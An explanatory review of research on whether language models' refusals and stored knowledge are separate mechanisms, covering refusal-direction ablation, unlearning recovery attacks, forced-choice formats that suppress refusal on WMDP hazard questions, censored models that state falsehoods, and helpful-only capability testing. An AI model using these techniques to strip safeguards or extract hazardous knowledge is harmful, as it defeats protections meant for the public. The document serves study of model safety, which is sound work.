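# Refusal and stored knowledge in language models: the evidence that they are separate mechanisms

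## What refusal, stored knowledge and dissociation mean

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns many facts from the text it is trained on. Companies that release these models as assistants then train them to decline some requests. A model may therefore fail to give an answer because it doesn't have it, or because it has it and declines to give it.

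Refusal means any reply that declines to give what the user asked for, whatever the reason. A refusal is a *safety refusal* if the model declines because the request looks harmful or breaks a policy, and an *epistemic abstention* if the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or replies that it does. Stored knowledge means information in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that some test can show the model uses or could use. Deciding whether refusal and stored knowledge rest on separate mechanisms requires examining the inside of the network and settling what would count as evidence. Researchers who study brain damage have argued about what counts as evidence for separate mechanisms since the 1950s, and much of their reasoning also applies to language models.

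### Four cases, two kinds of reply

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The knowledge is stored** | knows and answers | knows and refuses |
| **The knowledge is not stored** | does not know and answers anyway | does not know and refuses |

A user who reads "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether the model knows the answer or never learned it. The model's stated reason does not settle the matter, because a developer can train or instruct a model to claim ignorance of things it knows. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a control of this sort. The control used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text, with its parameters unchanged, and added to each of 120 questions an instruction to reply only "I don't know". A model that follows this instruction appears ignorant even though it has kept all its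 knowledge.

Answers are also ambiguous evidence of knowledge. A correct answer to an open question is decent evidence, but a correct answer chosen from four options is much weaker. A wrong answer may be a confabulation, meaning a fluent false answer in place of missing or suppressed knowledge. Suppressed knowledge stays in the weights but no longer reaches the output, and a model whose knowledge is suppressed can produce the same falsehoods as one that never had it.

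Automatic scoring does not help much with any of this. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains one of a list of stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model". This method is easy to run and repeat, but it sorts replies by their wording, so it does not distinguish between the two refusing cases. It would also count a reply that opens with a stock phrase and then answers in full.

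Finding the row therefore requires a test that goes beyond the model's reply. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides one for unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer holds specified knowledge. They count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by further training on data that has little to do with that knowledge. They reason that if nobody supplied the recovered information, the model already held it. A successful recovery therefore shows that the knowledge is present, but a failed one doesn't show that it is absent, because the method may have been too weak.

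Definitions in the field are not always this strict. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) first requires that the altered system neither exhibit nor retain the forgotten material, but a few lines later accepts its "suppression or removal". A model that reliably refuses no longer exhibits the material but may well retain it.

### How knowledge and refusal get into a model

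A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. The model stores facts because they help it predict the next token, even though nobody marks them as facts. Łucki and colleagues point out that the scale of the text makes it nearly impossible for developers to filter out everything dangerous beforehand.

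Refusal comes mainly from later training, although pretraining text also contains people declining things, and later training also adds some facts. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of replies to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Łucki and colleagues built such a training set for hazardous subjects by having GPT-4 write questions from technical documents. For each hazardous question, the preferred reply was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected reply was the correct answer. They swapped the two for questions on neighbouring harmless subjects.

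This recipe does not require the model to lose a fact, and the training data includes the correct answer as the response to avoid. That is a good reason to expect many cases of "knows and refuses", but it does not show that they occur. Training changes whatever weights reduce the error, and one way to reduce it might be to damage the model's ability to retrieve the fact.

### Tools for looking inside

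Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which the next layer receives. Most of the experiments read or edit activations because whatever leads to a refusal or an answer has to pass through them.

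A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as which of four options is correct. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the activations contain that information in some form, but the model may not use it.

The logit lens reads an intermediate layer as a prediction, without an extra classifier, by putting that layer's activation through the model's own final output step. Łucki and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice questions, reading off the scores of the letters A to D at every layer. They could decode correct answers at layer 19 of Zephyr-7B, the open model they worked with.

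Activation patching is a test of cause. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and watches whether the output changes to match. Doing this for every neuron is slow, and so Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used an approximation, attribution patching. For a pair of prompts such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", each neuron's score is

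score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference between the two answers depends on that neuron. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the difference and the output depends on it.

Ablation removes a component from a model's computation to see what depends on it. Researchers can set the component's activation to zero, set it to its average, or replace it with its value from a contrasting prompt. Han and colleagues tried all three and got similar results, which is reassuring because setting a component to zero may put the model in a state it never otherwise enters.

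### Directions, and what it means to project one out

Much of the work on refusal edits a direction in activation space instead of a neuron. To find it, the researcher picks a layer and a token position, commonly the last token of the prompt, and records the activation h for n prompts x that the model refuses and m prompts y that it answers. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

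r = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(yⱼ)

Dividing r by its own length gives a vector of length one, r̂. To project the direction out of an activation means to subtract the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here h · r̂ is the dot product, which measures how far h points along r̂. For example, with two dimensions instead of several thousand, if h = (5, 0) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3. The subtraction then removes (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with r̂ is zero. The subtraction keeps everything at right angles to r̂ and removes everything along it, including anything besides refusal that the model wrote there. The opposite edit adds the vector at some strength s, giving h′ = h + s r. Arditi and colleagues made both edits in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They removed the direction at every layer and token position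 to stop refusals of harmful requests, and added it to produce refusals of harmless ones.

A difference of averages picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts on average, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are used. *Beyond Forgetting* builds its refusal vector from harmful and harmless instructions, so the vector may carry the judgement that a request is harmful as well as the decision to decline. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning* uses 32 questions, each in two versions, one asking for an accurate answer and one stating that the person is unknown and demanding "I don't know". This pairing removes differences of subject matter, but it isolates something closer to abstention on command. Both vectors are called a "refusal direction", but they may not point the same way. A direction computed from one dataset can also work poorly on another.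 *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) lists this among its limitations, because it computed its direction from BeaverTails, a set of safety examples, and applied it to technical questions.

### WMDP and the correction for guessing

Those technical questions come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a stand-in for measuring hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology part has 1,273 questions and the cybersecurity part has 1,987. The benchmark is only a proxy because picking the right option about a laboratory technique doesn't show that a model could guide someone through it.

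WMDP is useful here because it can be used as a forced choice, a test in which the model must pick one of the listed options and so cannot refuse. Łucki and colleagues treat the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused when writing freely. On the biology questions, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%, and a version modified with RMU, a widely studied unlearning method, scored 29.9%.

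A model with no knowledge at all scores about 25%, so these percentages need a correction. Suppose the model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Its accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/4, or 0.25 + 0.75k, and turning that round gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The corrected score is 0.394/0.75, or 52.5%, for the original model and 0.049/0.75, or 6.5%, for the unlearned one. About an eighth of the performance seems to have survived by the corrected scores, compared with a little under half by the raw scores. The remainder is not obviously zero, because pure guessing on 1,273 questions would land within about 1.2 points of 25% two times in three, and 29.9% is roughly four times that distance away.

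The correction assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. Real models can rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, which inflates k, and some favour a particular letter when guessing. A model trained to avoid a subject may avoid the right option and score below zero. Also, k measures only the knowledge that shows in the model's choice of letter, and the weights may hold more. Łucki and colleagues trained a copy of Zephyr with DPO to prefer refusals. It scored 27.9%, for a k of 3.9%, lower than the unlearned copy, yet they recovered most of its knowledge.

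### One-way dissociations

A dissociation is a change that affects one ability and leaves another intact. Neuropsychologists have used dissociations for decades to argue about the structure of the mind, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) illustrates this with two patients. One of them, HM, had an operation that removed parts of both temporal lobes. Afterwards he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory worked, but he could not form long-term memories of new events. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that information passes through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. On this theory, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and something more, which HM had lost.

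KF, who had a severe head injury, showed the reverse. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, but his long-term learning was normal. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard of the case, he said it was theoretically impossible, as it was under the one-route theory. The two patients together make a double dissociation, a pair of opposite dissociations, and they shifted opinion towards a theory with a separate route into long-term memory.

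HM's case alone could not have done that, because one task may simply be harder than the other. For example, Chater and Ganis (1991) note that many people who can walk normally can hardly run. This is because running requires more from the same lungs and legs, not because it uses different parts of the body. A subsystem at half capacity may be enough for one task and too little for the other. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists such differences in demand first among the artefacts that can mislead anyone reasoning from patients to normal function.

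If an edit to a language model removes refusal without changing its knowledge score, that result doesn't by itself show that the two have separate mechanisms. Refusal might have its own mechanism, or it might share one with stored knowledge and be easier to disrupt.

Floor and ceiling effects can also hide an edit's effect, because a score with no room to move will look unaffected. A model that scores 29.9% on WMDP can lose only 4.9 points before it reaches chance, so an edit that destroyed all its remaining knowledge of the subject would look mild. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so an edit could weaken the tendency to refuse considerably before the refusal rate fell. Łucki and colleagues had a version of this problem in cybersecurity, where the gap between the original and unlearned models was much smaller than in biology, which made the results volatile. They therefore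 report their main results on the biology questions.

### A double dissociation from a single resource

A double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single one because a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain both results. If answering were just the harder task, any damage that abolished refusal should also impair answering. But the two results have to cross in the right way, and a hypothetical example shows how they can fail to do so.

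Suppose that refusal and factual recall both depend on one resource, how well the model recognises the subject of a question. The quality of this recognition, q, runs from 0 (no recognition) to 1 (intact). Both abilities are scored as percentages of the intact model's performance, with recall measured by forced choice. The refusal score is 100 when q is at least 0.6, 0 when q is 0.4 or less, and changes linearly in between. The recall score is 100q.

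| | q | Refusal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A, lightly damaged | 0.70 | 100 | 70 |
| Model B, heavily damaged | 0.45 | 25 | 45 |

Models A and B differ only in how much they have left of a single resource, but their results could be mistaken for a double dissociation. Model A refuses perfectly but has lost nearly a third of its recall, while Model B does better at recall than at refusal.

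Model A scores higher than Model B on both tasks, so a difference in q alone could explain their scores. Shallice's remedy, as Davies describes it, is to require that each damaged system do significantly better than the other on one of the two tasks. A Model C with refusal at 25 and recall at 90 would pass this test against A. Refusal at 25 requires q to be 0.45, and recall at 90 requires 0.90, so no single value of q gives both. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves more generally that a double dissociation between two measures rules out a single common source if both measures rise with whatever drives them.

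The assumption that both scores rise together matters a great deal for refusal. If an experimenter measures knowledge by counting correct answers in free text, a model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer. Making the model less willing to answer will therefore raise refusals and lower correct answers, so the two scores will cross even though its knowledge has not changed. This is the best argument for measuring knowledge in a way that refusal cannot affect.

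Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, worried more generally that single processes can mimic double dissociations as well as single ones. They proposed a stricter pattern called reversed association, in which the two scores move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, express the task scores as t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p), where p is the single process. If g₁ and g₂ each only rise or only fall as p increases, then t₁ plotted against t₂ must also only rise or only fall. A curve that does both refutes the single process, even when the two functions run in opposite directions, as they do with the willingness dial. State-trace analysis puts this test into practice by plotting one score against the other and checking for departures from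 a steadily rising or falling curve. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many well-known dissociations have disappeared when tested this way.

Even a reversed association does not prove that two processes are independent of each other. Dunn and Kirsner held that it does, but Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample. In it, one task score is t₁ = p₁ + p₂, and the first process fully determines the second through p₂ = −p₁². The score is then t₁ = p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards. If the score on a second task always rises with p₁, the two scores show a reversed association even though the processes cannot vary separately.

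### Why a true double dissociation does not prove separate modules

Even if a double dissociation is real and the measures are sound, it need not mean that the two tasks depend on separate systems. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives two examples. In the first, one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. This doesn't show that the body has one system for digesting prawns and another for peanuts. The body processes both foods in almost the same way, and a fault in some small chemical detail is enough to cause either allergy. The second example involves no specialised parts. A person who injures the right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard, while a person who injures a leg can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the right hand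 and the legs, and they dissociate only because each has a backup for a different injury.

A language model could have an equivalent. Refusing and answering use the same processes for reading the question, recognizing its subject and writing sentences, and they might differ only in a small late step.

The best-known counterexample comes from neural networks. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut damaged a network that had learned to read words. The damage impaired its reading of concrete words in some cases and abstract words in others. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, ran a similar test on a simpler network that linked letters directly to meanings. They made 100 copies and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. After damage to the links from letters to meanings, most copies did worse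 on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to a single set of connections had therefore produced both halves of a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute such results to statistics, because with enough damaged networks the two tails of a bell curve will look like opposite syndromes.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, was not persuaded. He argued that single units in very small networks act as little modules, and that removing one changes performance in arbitrary ways. When he and Chater enlarged their networks, the double dissociations disappeared, leaving only one-way effects in which performance on regular items held up longer. He thought Plaut's two damage sites contributed to the two kinds of word in different degrees, so the dispute was mostly over the word "module".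 His objection to small networks also has some force against Malharin and colleagues, whose network knew 80 words. Dissociations in models with billions of weights are a little less likely to be artifacts of this kind, because the effects of single units should average out. That offers hardly any reassurance when the experimenter edits one carefully chosen direction.

Large language models have some division of labour. Han and colleagues studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they ablated the top 0.1% of neurons by attribution score. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, and accuracy in other domains fell by 2.5%. The pattern held in both directions between domains, giving many double dissociations. The separation was weaker for physical reasoning,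 where ablation reduced accuracy by 16.0% within the domain and 4.1% outside it. None of the 46 tasks tested refusal, so the result shows only that a transformer can develop this kind of specialisation without anyone building it in.

Davies thinks a double dissociation should be weighed with all the other evidence for and against competing theories. On this view, it need not prove a theory, because no scientific finding entails the theory that explains it. That seems right, and researchers who study language models have some advantages in weighing the evidence. They have an exact copy of the model from before the edit and can undo the edit at will, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries.

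Neuropsychologists also assume that damage only removes parts of a system, but this assumption holds less well for language models. Ablation roughly fits it, but further training does not, because training can add things. According to Łucki and colleagues, RMU introduces persistent noise into the residual stream once the model detects hazardous material. The failures of a model altered in this way are a poor guide to how the original was organised.

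### Three claims that are easy to run together

The weakest claim that such experiments can support is that refusal and knowledge are *separate behaviours*. This requires only that the model can show one without the other, as when it declines a question in one form and answers it in another. Most of the fallacies above apply fully to this claim, and it is compatible with almost any internal structure.

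To claim *separable interventions* is to claim that one edit changes refusal without changing knowledge, and another changes knowledge without changing refusal. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defines modules in a similar way. Two parts of a process are modules if and only if each can change without the other. He requires the lack of effect to be general, so an edit to refusal should leave knowledge unchanged both in the intact model and in one that has already lost some knowledge. He also wants pure measures, each of which reflects only one part. His example is signal detection theory, which uses a person's hits and false alarms to compute one number for how well they can tell a signal from noise and another for how ready they are to say "yes". Using a forced-choice score and a refusal rate is a similar attempt to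 separate how well a model can identify the right answer from how readily it gives one. Separable interventions may be all that matters to a developer who wants to know whether a safeguard will hold.

Refusal and recall are *separate mechanisms* if different components of the model carry them out and share little beyond the general processing of text. Interventions that change one without much affecting the other are evidence of this but fall well short of establishing it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) illustrates why with a related question, whether one model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, has two kinds of refusal. The researchers split the refusal direction into a component tied to harmful content and a component tied to questions about the model itself. At layer 20, ablating either component mainly affected its own kind of request. They point out that two independent refusal circuits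 would produce this result, but so would two upstream classifiers feeding a common path to refusal. So they repeated the ablation at layers 9 and 31. Ablating the harmful-content component had almost no effect on harmful requests at layer 9, and at layer 31 it also changed how the model handled questions about itself. The layer 31 result suggests that the activations there carry the wording of a refusal more than the category of request that triggered it, which fits a shared final stage better than two circuits that stay separate to the end.

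## Models that refuse a question in one form and answer it in another

Asking again in a different form is the simplest way to find out whether a model knows an answer it has declined to give. If the model then answers correctly, and the new wording did not reveal the answer, it already had the knowledge when it refused. This test requires no access to the network's internals. On its own, it can show only that refusal and knowledge are separate behaviours, but one group of researchers has also studied how the change of form affects the internals of two models.

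### WMDP questions with and without the options

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on all 3,668 WMDP questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The multiple-choice form showed the four options and told the model to reply with a letter only. The researchers counted a refusal whenever the most probable next token was not A, B, C or D. The open-ended form left out the options, so the researchers reworded 830 questions that depended on them. They sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't".

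Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in 1.3%. Llama refused some questions in at least six of its ten open-ended replies, but it almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form. It also chose the right letter for them about as often as it did for questions it had never refused, and the researchers found no significant correlation between how often Llama refused a question and whether it answered the multiple-choice version correctly.

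Guessing cannot produce this pattern, because it raises the scores of both groups alike. If Llama had mainly refused questions it couldn't answer, its accuracy on them should have dropped towards 25%. Llama therefore seems to have known the answers to many of the questions it refused. However, the researchers scored the open-ended replies only for refusal, not for accuracy, so the experiment does not show how many of the refused questions Llama could have answered in its own words. The lack of a significant correlation is also weaker evidence than showing that the two accuracies are equal.

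### What the change of form does inside the model

The researchers' explanation is that the model settles on a letter quickly, and that this prevents a slower build-up towards refusal. To follow a reply as it forms, they used the tuned lens. It works like the logit lens, except that each layer gets its own small correction, trained so that the layer's reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible:

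p = softmax(W · norm(A h + b))

Here h is the activation at that layer, A and b are the correction, norm rescales the result, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers tracked the probabilities of the correct letter and of the word "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies.

In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumps between layers 15 and 18 of Llama's 32, while the probability of "I" stays close to zero at every layer. The curves look the same whether or not Llama refuses the question in open-ended form. In open-ended form, the probability of "I" rises gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and rises higher for questions that Llama usually refuses. In Qwen, the letter appears in layers 22–25, and refusal builds over layers 16–35.

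The researchers trained a separate lens for each format, which is a reason for some caution. Llama nearly always answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, so a lens trained on those prompts is biased toward letters, which could flatten the curve for "I" in the earlier layers. That bias would not favor the correct letter over the others, so the jump at layers 15–18 is more reliable.

The refusal direction offers a check that does not depend on the lens. The researchers measured its cosine similarity to each activation, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for right angles, to 1 for the same direction. These are the results at layer 11 of Llama:

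| Prompts | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |
| Usually refused questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Usually refused questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |

The similarity for the multiple-choice versions is about a third of that for the open-ended versions, and on this measure the multiple-choice versions are barely distinguishable from harmless prompts. Even the open-ended versions reach only a third of the harmful reference.

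The researchers then removed the direction from Llama's activations. This made "I" less probable on open-ended questions that the model usually refuses but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter in multiple choice, which is a one-way dissociation.

To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, they examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they calculated how much its output directly raises the scores of the letters A to D, averaged over questions the model had answered correctly. They then ablated the ten heads in Llama that raised them most and tested it on new questions that it answered correctly in multiple choice but usually refused in open-ended form. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating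 ten random heads from the same layers changed little.

Even after the sevenfold rise, to 0.05, the model would begin a refusal only about one time in twenty. Some of the rise may also have occurred without any refusal process restarting. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when the correct letter loses 0.12, other tokens must gain it. Ablating random heads doesn't control for this, because it left the letter almost as probable as before. In Qwen, the letter remained probable after the ablation and "I" stayed near zero. The researchers report the same failure under the system prompt that forces a letter.

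### The instruction matters more than the options

The order of the layers is stronger evidence against the idea that the letter displaces refusal. The gap in similarity to the refusal direction is already present at layer 11, but the letter emerges at layers 15–18 and the ablated heads are in layers 24–31. Information passes from earlier layers to later ones, so nothing at layer 15 or later can lower a similarity measured at layer 11, and some earlier step must cause the gap.

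Another experiment in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* suggests that the instruction to reply with only a letter is what suppresses refusal. It used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice, and varied the text around them. With the question and the four options but no instruction, the probability of "I" was still about 0.5. Adding a sentence that presented the item as a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings gave the same result, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

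This is the best causal evidence in the paper. Using the same measure throughout, the researchers found that changing one sentence cut the refusal signal to a tenth of its level, whereas ablating the heads restored only about a tenth of what the instruction had removed. The result also held in Qwen. It suggests that the letter-only instruction changes how the model processes the request from an early layer onwards. That change may cause both the quick choice of a letter and the missing refusal, without either causing the other.

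Apart from this result, the evidence from Qwen is weak. Its similarity scores were close to zero in both formats, and the comparison used 67 refused questions, 40 of which the model answered correctly in multiple choice. The researchers call the Qwen similarity results suggestive. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and nobody has shown that the same layers or heads matter in a larger model.

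The behavioural effect is more general. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models refused less when they had to choose an answer and had no option to decline. Adding that option largely restored refusal in several of the models.

Differences in scoring can create format effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same benchmark items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. The open-ended form scored 4.8 percentage points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On a general knowledge test it scored 9.2 points lower. None of these tests covers hazardous knowledge. Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter and the open-ended answers with an AI judge, and attributes the gaps to measurement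 rather than to a change in how safe the models are. The choice of judge also mattered, because counting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The WMDP study has a similar weakness, because it scored responses by matching phrases in one format and by reading the next token in the other. This difference in scoring is unlikely to explain why Llama almost never refused multiple-choice versions of questions that it otherwise refused more than half the time. It cannot explain the effect of the instruction, because the measure stayed the same in that comparison, but it could easily affect smaller differences. Most WMDP scores come from the multiple-choice format, so unlearning tests that rely on them largely bypass refusal.

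### Models trained to censor

Researchers have good reasons to avoid getting full answers to hazardous questions from a model. Questions about politically censored subjects don't have this problem, because the facts are public and anyone can check a long reply in detail. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and they release the weights of many of these models.

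In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote a test of 90 questions on 12 such subjects. To get the correct answers, they sampled 20 replies to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model from OpenAI. They split the replies into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them, which left more than 1,500 reference facts. They then sampled ten replies per question from each censored model, and an AI judge recorded which facts each reply mentioned or contradicted. A reply counted as a refusal only if it gave no information on the subject.

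The main experiments used two Qwen3 models, and some of the work was repeated on three much larger ones. All the figures below are percentages from ordinary use, before any attempt to get round the censorship.

| Model | Replies that refuse | Replies with a false claim | Facts in a single reply | Facts across ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (uncensored) | 0.0 | 3.9 | 82.0 | 97.8 |
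| Qwen3-32B | 6.4 | 36.6 | 44.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.6 | 45.4 | 14.1 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16.1 | 37.6 | 14.8 | 26.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6 | 43.9 | 24.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0 | 43.8 | 25.4 | 39.5 |

The last column counts a fact if the ten replies together mentioned it more often than they contradicted it. Repeating the same question raised Qwen3-32B's share of facts from 45% to 69%. These occasional correct answers are good evidence of retained knowledge, because a model is unlikely to guess a particular name or date correctly.

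All five censored models in this test replied with a false claim more than twice as often as they refused, so the results mainly show that training can suppress knowledge without removing it. They are less direct evidence about what happens when a model refuses.

Casademunt and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that reduced the number of refusals. They started with 960 questions, sampled five replies to each from Qwen3-32B, and had a judge score every reply for accuracy, with 0 for false, 50 for a refusal and 100 for correct. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest averages and used ten of them to tune their methods. A question that the model refused every time would average 50, so it would be chosen after one that drew four false replies and one correct reply, which would average 20. The procedure therefore selected against questions that the model always refuses, and the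 6.4% in the table is a poor guide to how often Qwen3-32B refuses political questions in general. The bias should be weaker for the other four models, whose replies were not used in the selection.

Models also stated more facts about censored subjects after changes that could not have taught them anything about those subjects, which is further evidence that they had retained the knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on general examples of honesty, and the share of facts across ten replies rose from 26% to 73%. With the three large models, they changed only the context, adding truthful answers to unrelated questions. The share of facts in a single reply rose from 15% to 74% in DeepSeek-R1, from 25% to 62% in MiniMax-M2.5, and from 25% to 45% in Qwen3.5. In Qwen3-32B, examples of ordinary chat also made replies noticeably more honest, so much of the effect may come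 from filling the context rather than from the honesty of the examples. No method completely stopped the false statements.

Whether a model identifies its own false replies as false also depends on how the researcher asks. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its earlier replies as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 81% of the untruthful replies and 8% of the truthful ones, not far behind GPT-4.1 mini, which flagged 90% and 6%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking flagged 96% of its untruthful replies, but also 29% of its truthful ones. When the researchers instead asked it directly whether its last reply had contained anything inaccurate, it said yes for only 21% of untruthful replies and 52% of truthful ones. The results from the first method suggest that the models can often tell when their own statements are false, but they may partly be recognising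 the style of official statements, which would not require knowing the facts.

### Changing the language

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports a similar contrast between languages. GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave accurate answers in English to all 32 politically sensitive questions, including pointed ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The English answers show that the weights hold the facts, but the model might not have been able to retrieve them in Chinese, because a model can learn something from English text and recall it less well in another language.

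A model can also stop refusing questions but still give censored answers. Frank put 16 questions in Chinese to successive Qwen models. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused four. Two Qwen3.5 models released in February 2026 refused none, but their answers scored 5 out of 5 on a scale of how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party's position. Qwen3-8B's answers had already averaged 4.83, so the main change was that the newer models gave slanted answers where the older one had refused.

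With 16 questions, a single reply changes the refusal rate by six percentage points, and one AI judge provided the scores for slant. Frank's wider survey of 46 models shows how misleading such small samples can be. One model appeared to censor questions about China more often than matched questions about the West, but the gap was 88 percentage points with 8 questions of each kind and 9 points with 32. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) supports the general pattern. It reports that Chinese-developed models shift from refusing towards deflecting when the conversation is in Chinese, so an audit that counts only refusals overstates compliance.

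### Capability tests on versions that do not refuse

Companies that test their own models for dangerous capabilities face the same ambiguity, because a refusal on such a test looks like ignorance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, addresses this by giving two scores for each biology test, one that counts refusals as failures and one that counts them as successes. The second score is an upper limit on what the model could have scored. The thresholds below are levels of expert performance that OpenAI uses as warning signs, and all figures are percentages.

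| Test | Format | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | Open-ended | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Open-ended | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The adjustment raises Astra's score above the threshold on the tacit knowledge test, which asks about practical laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print. The gap between its two scores means that the model refused, or only partly answered, about 27% of the questions. If it had answered those as accurately as the rest, it would have scored 63.3/(100 − 26.7), or 86%, which is also above the threshold. The WMDP results for Llama give this assumption some support, but it could still be wrong for Astra, because the questions a model refuses may also be the harder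 ones.

This test is also a clear exception to the finding that models almost never refuse multiple-choice questions. Astra declined more of its four-option questions than it did questions on either open-ended test. That fits the result from Llama, which kept refusing when it saw the options without the instruction to answer only with a letter. The comparison is loose, however, because the tests cover different material and Astra is far more capable than Llama and had different safety training.

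The other solution is to test a *helpful-only* version, a copy of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse. OpenAI does this for its most serious category of biological risk because it has trained the released model to refuse many requests in that area. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that expert testing, trials of how much the model helps people, and some automated tests were prone to "refusal-based underperformance", so it took several scores from a helpful-only version.

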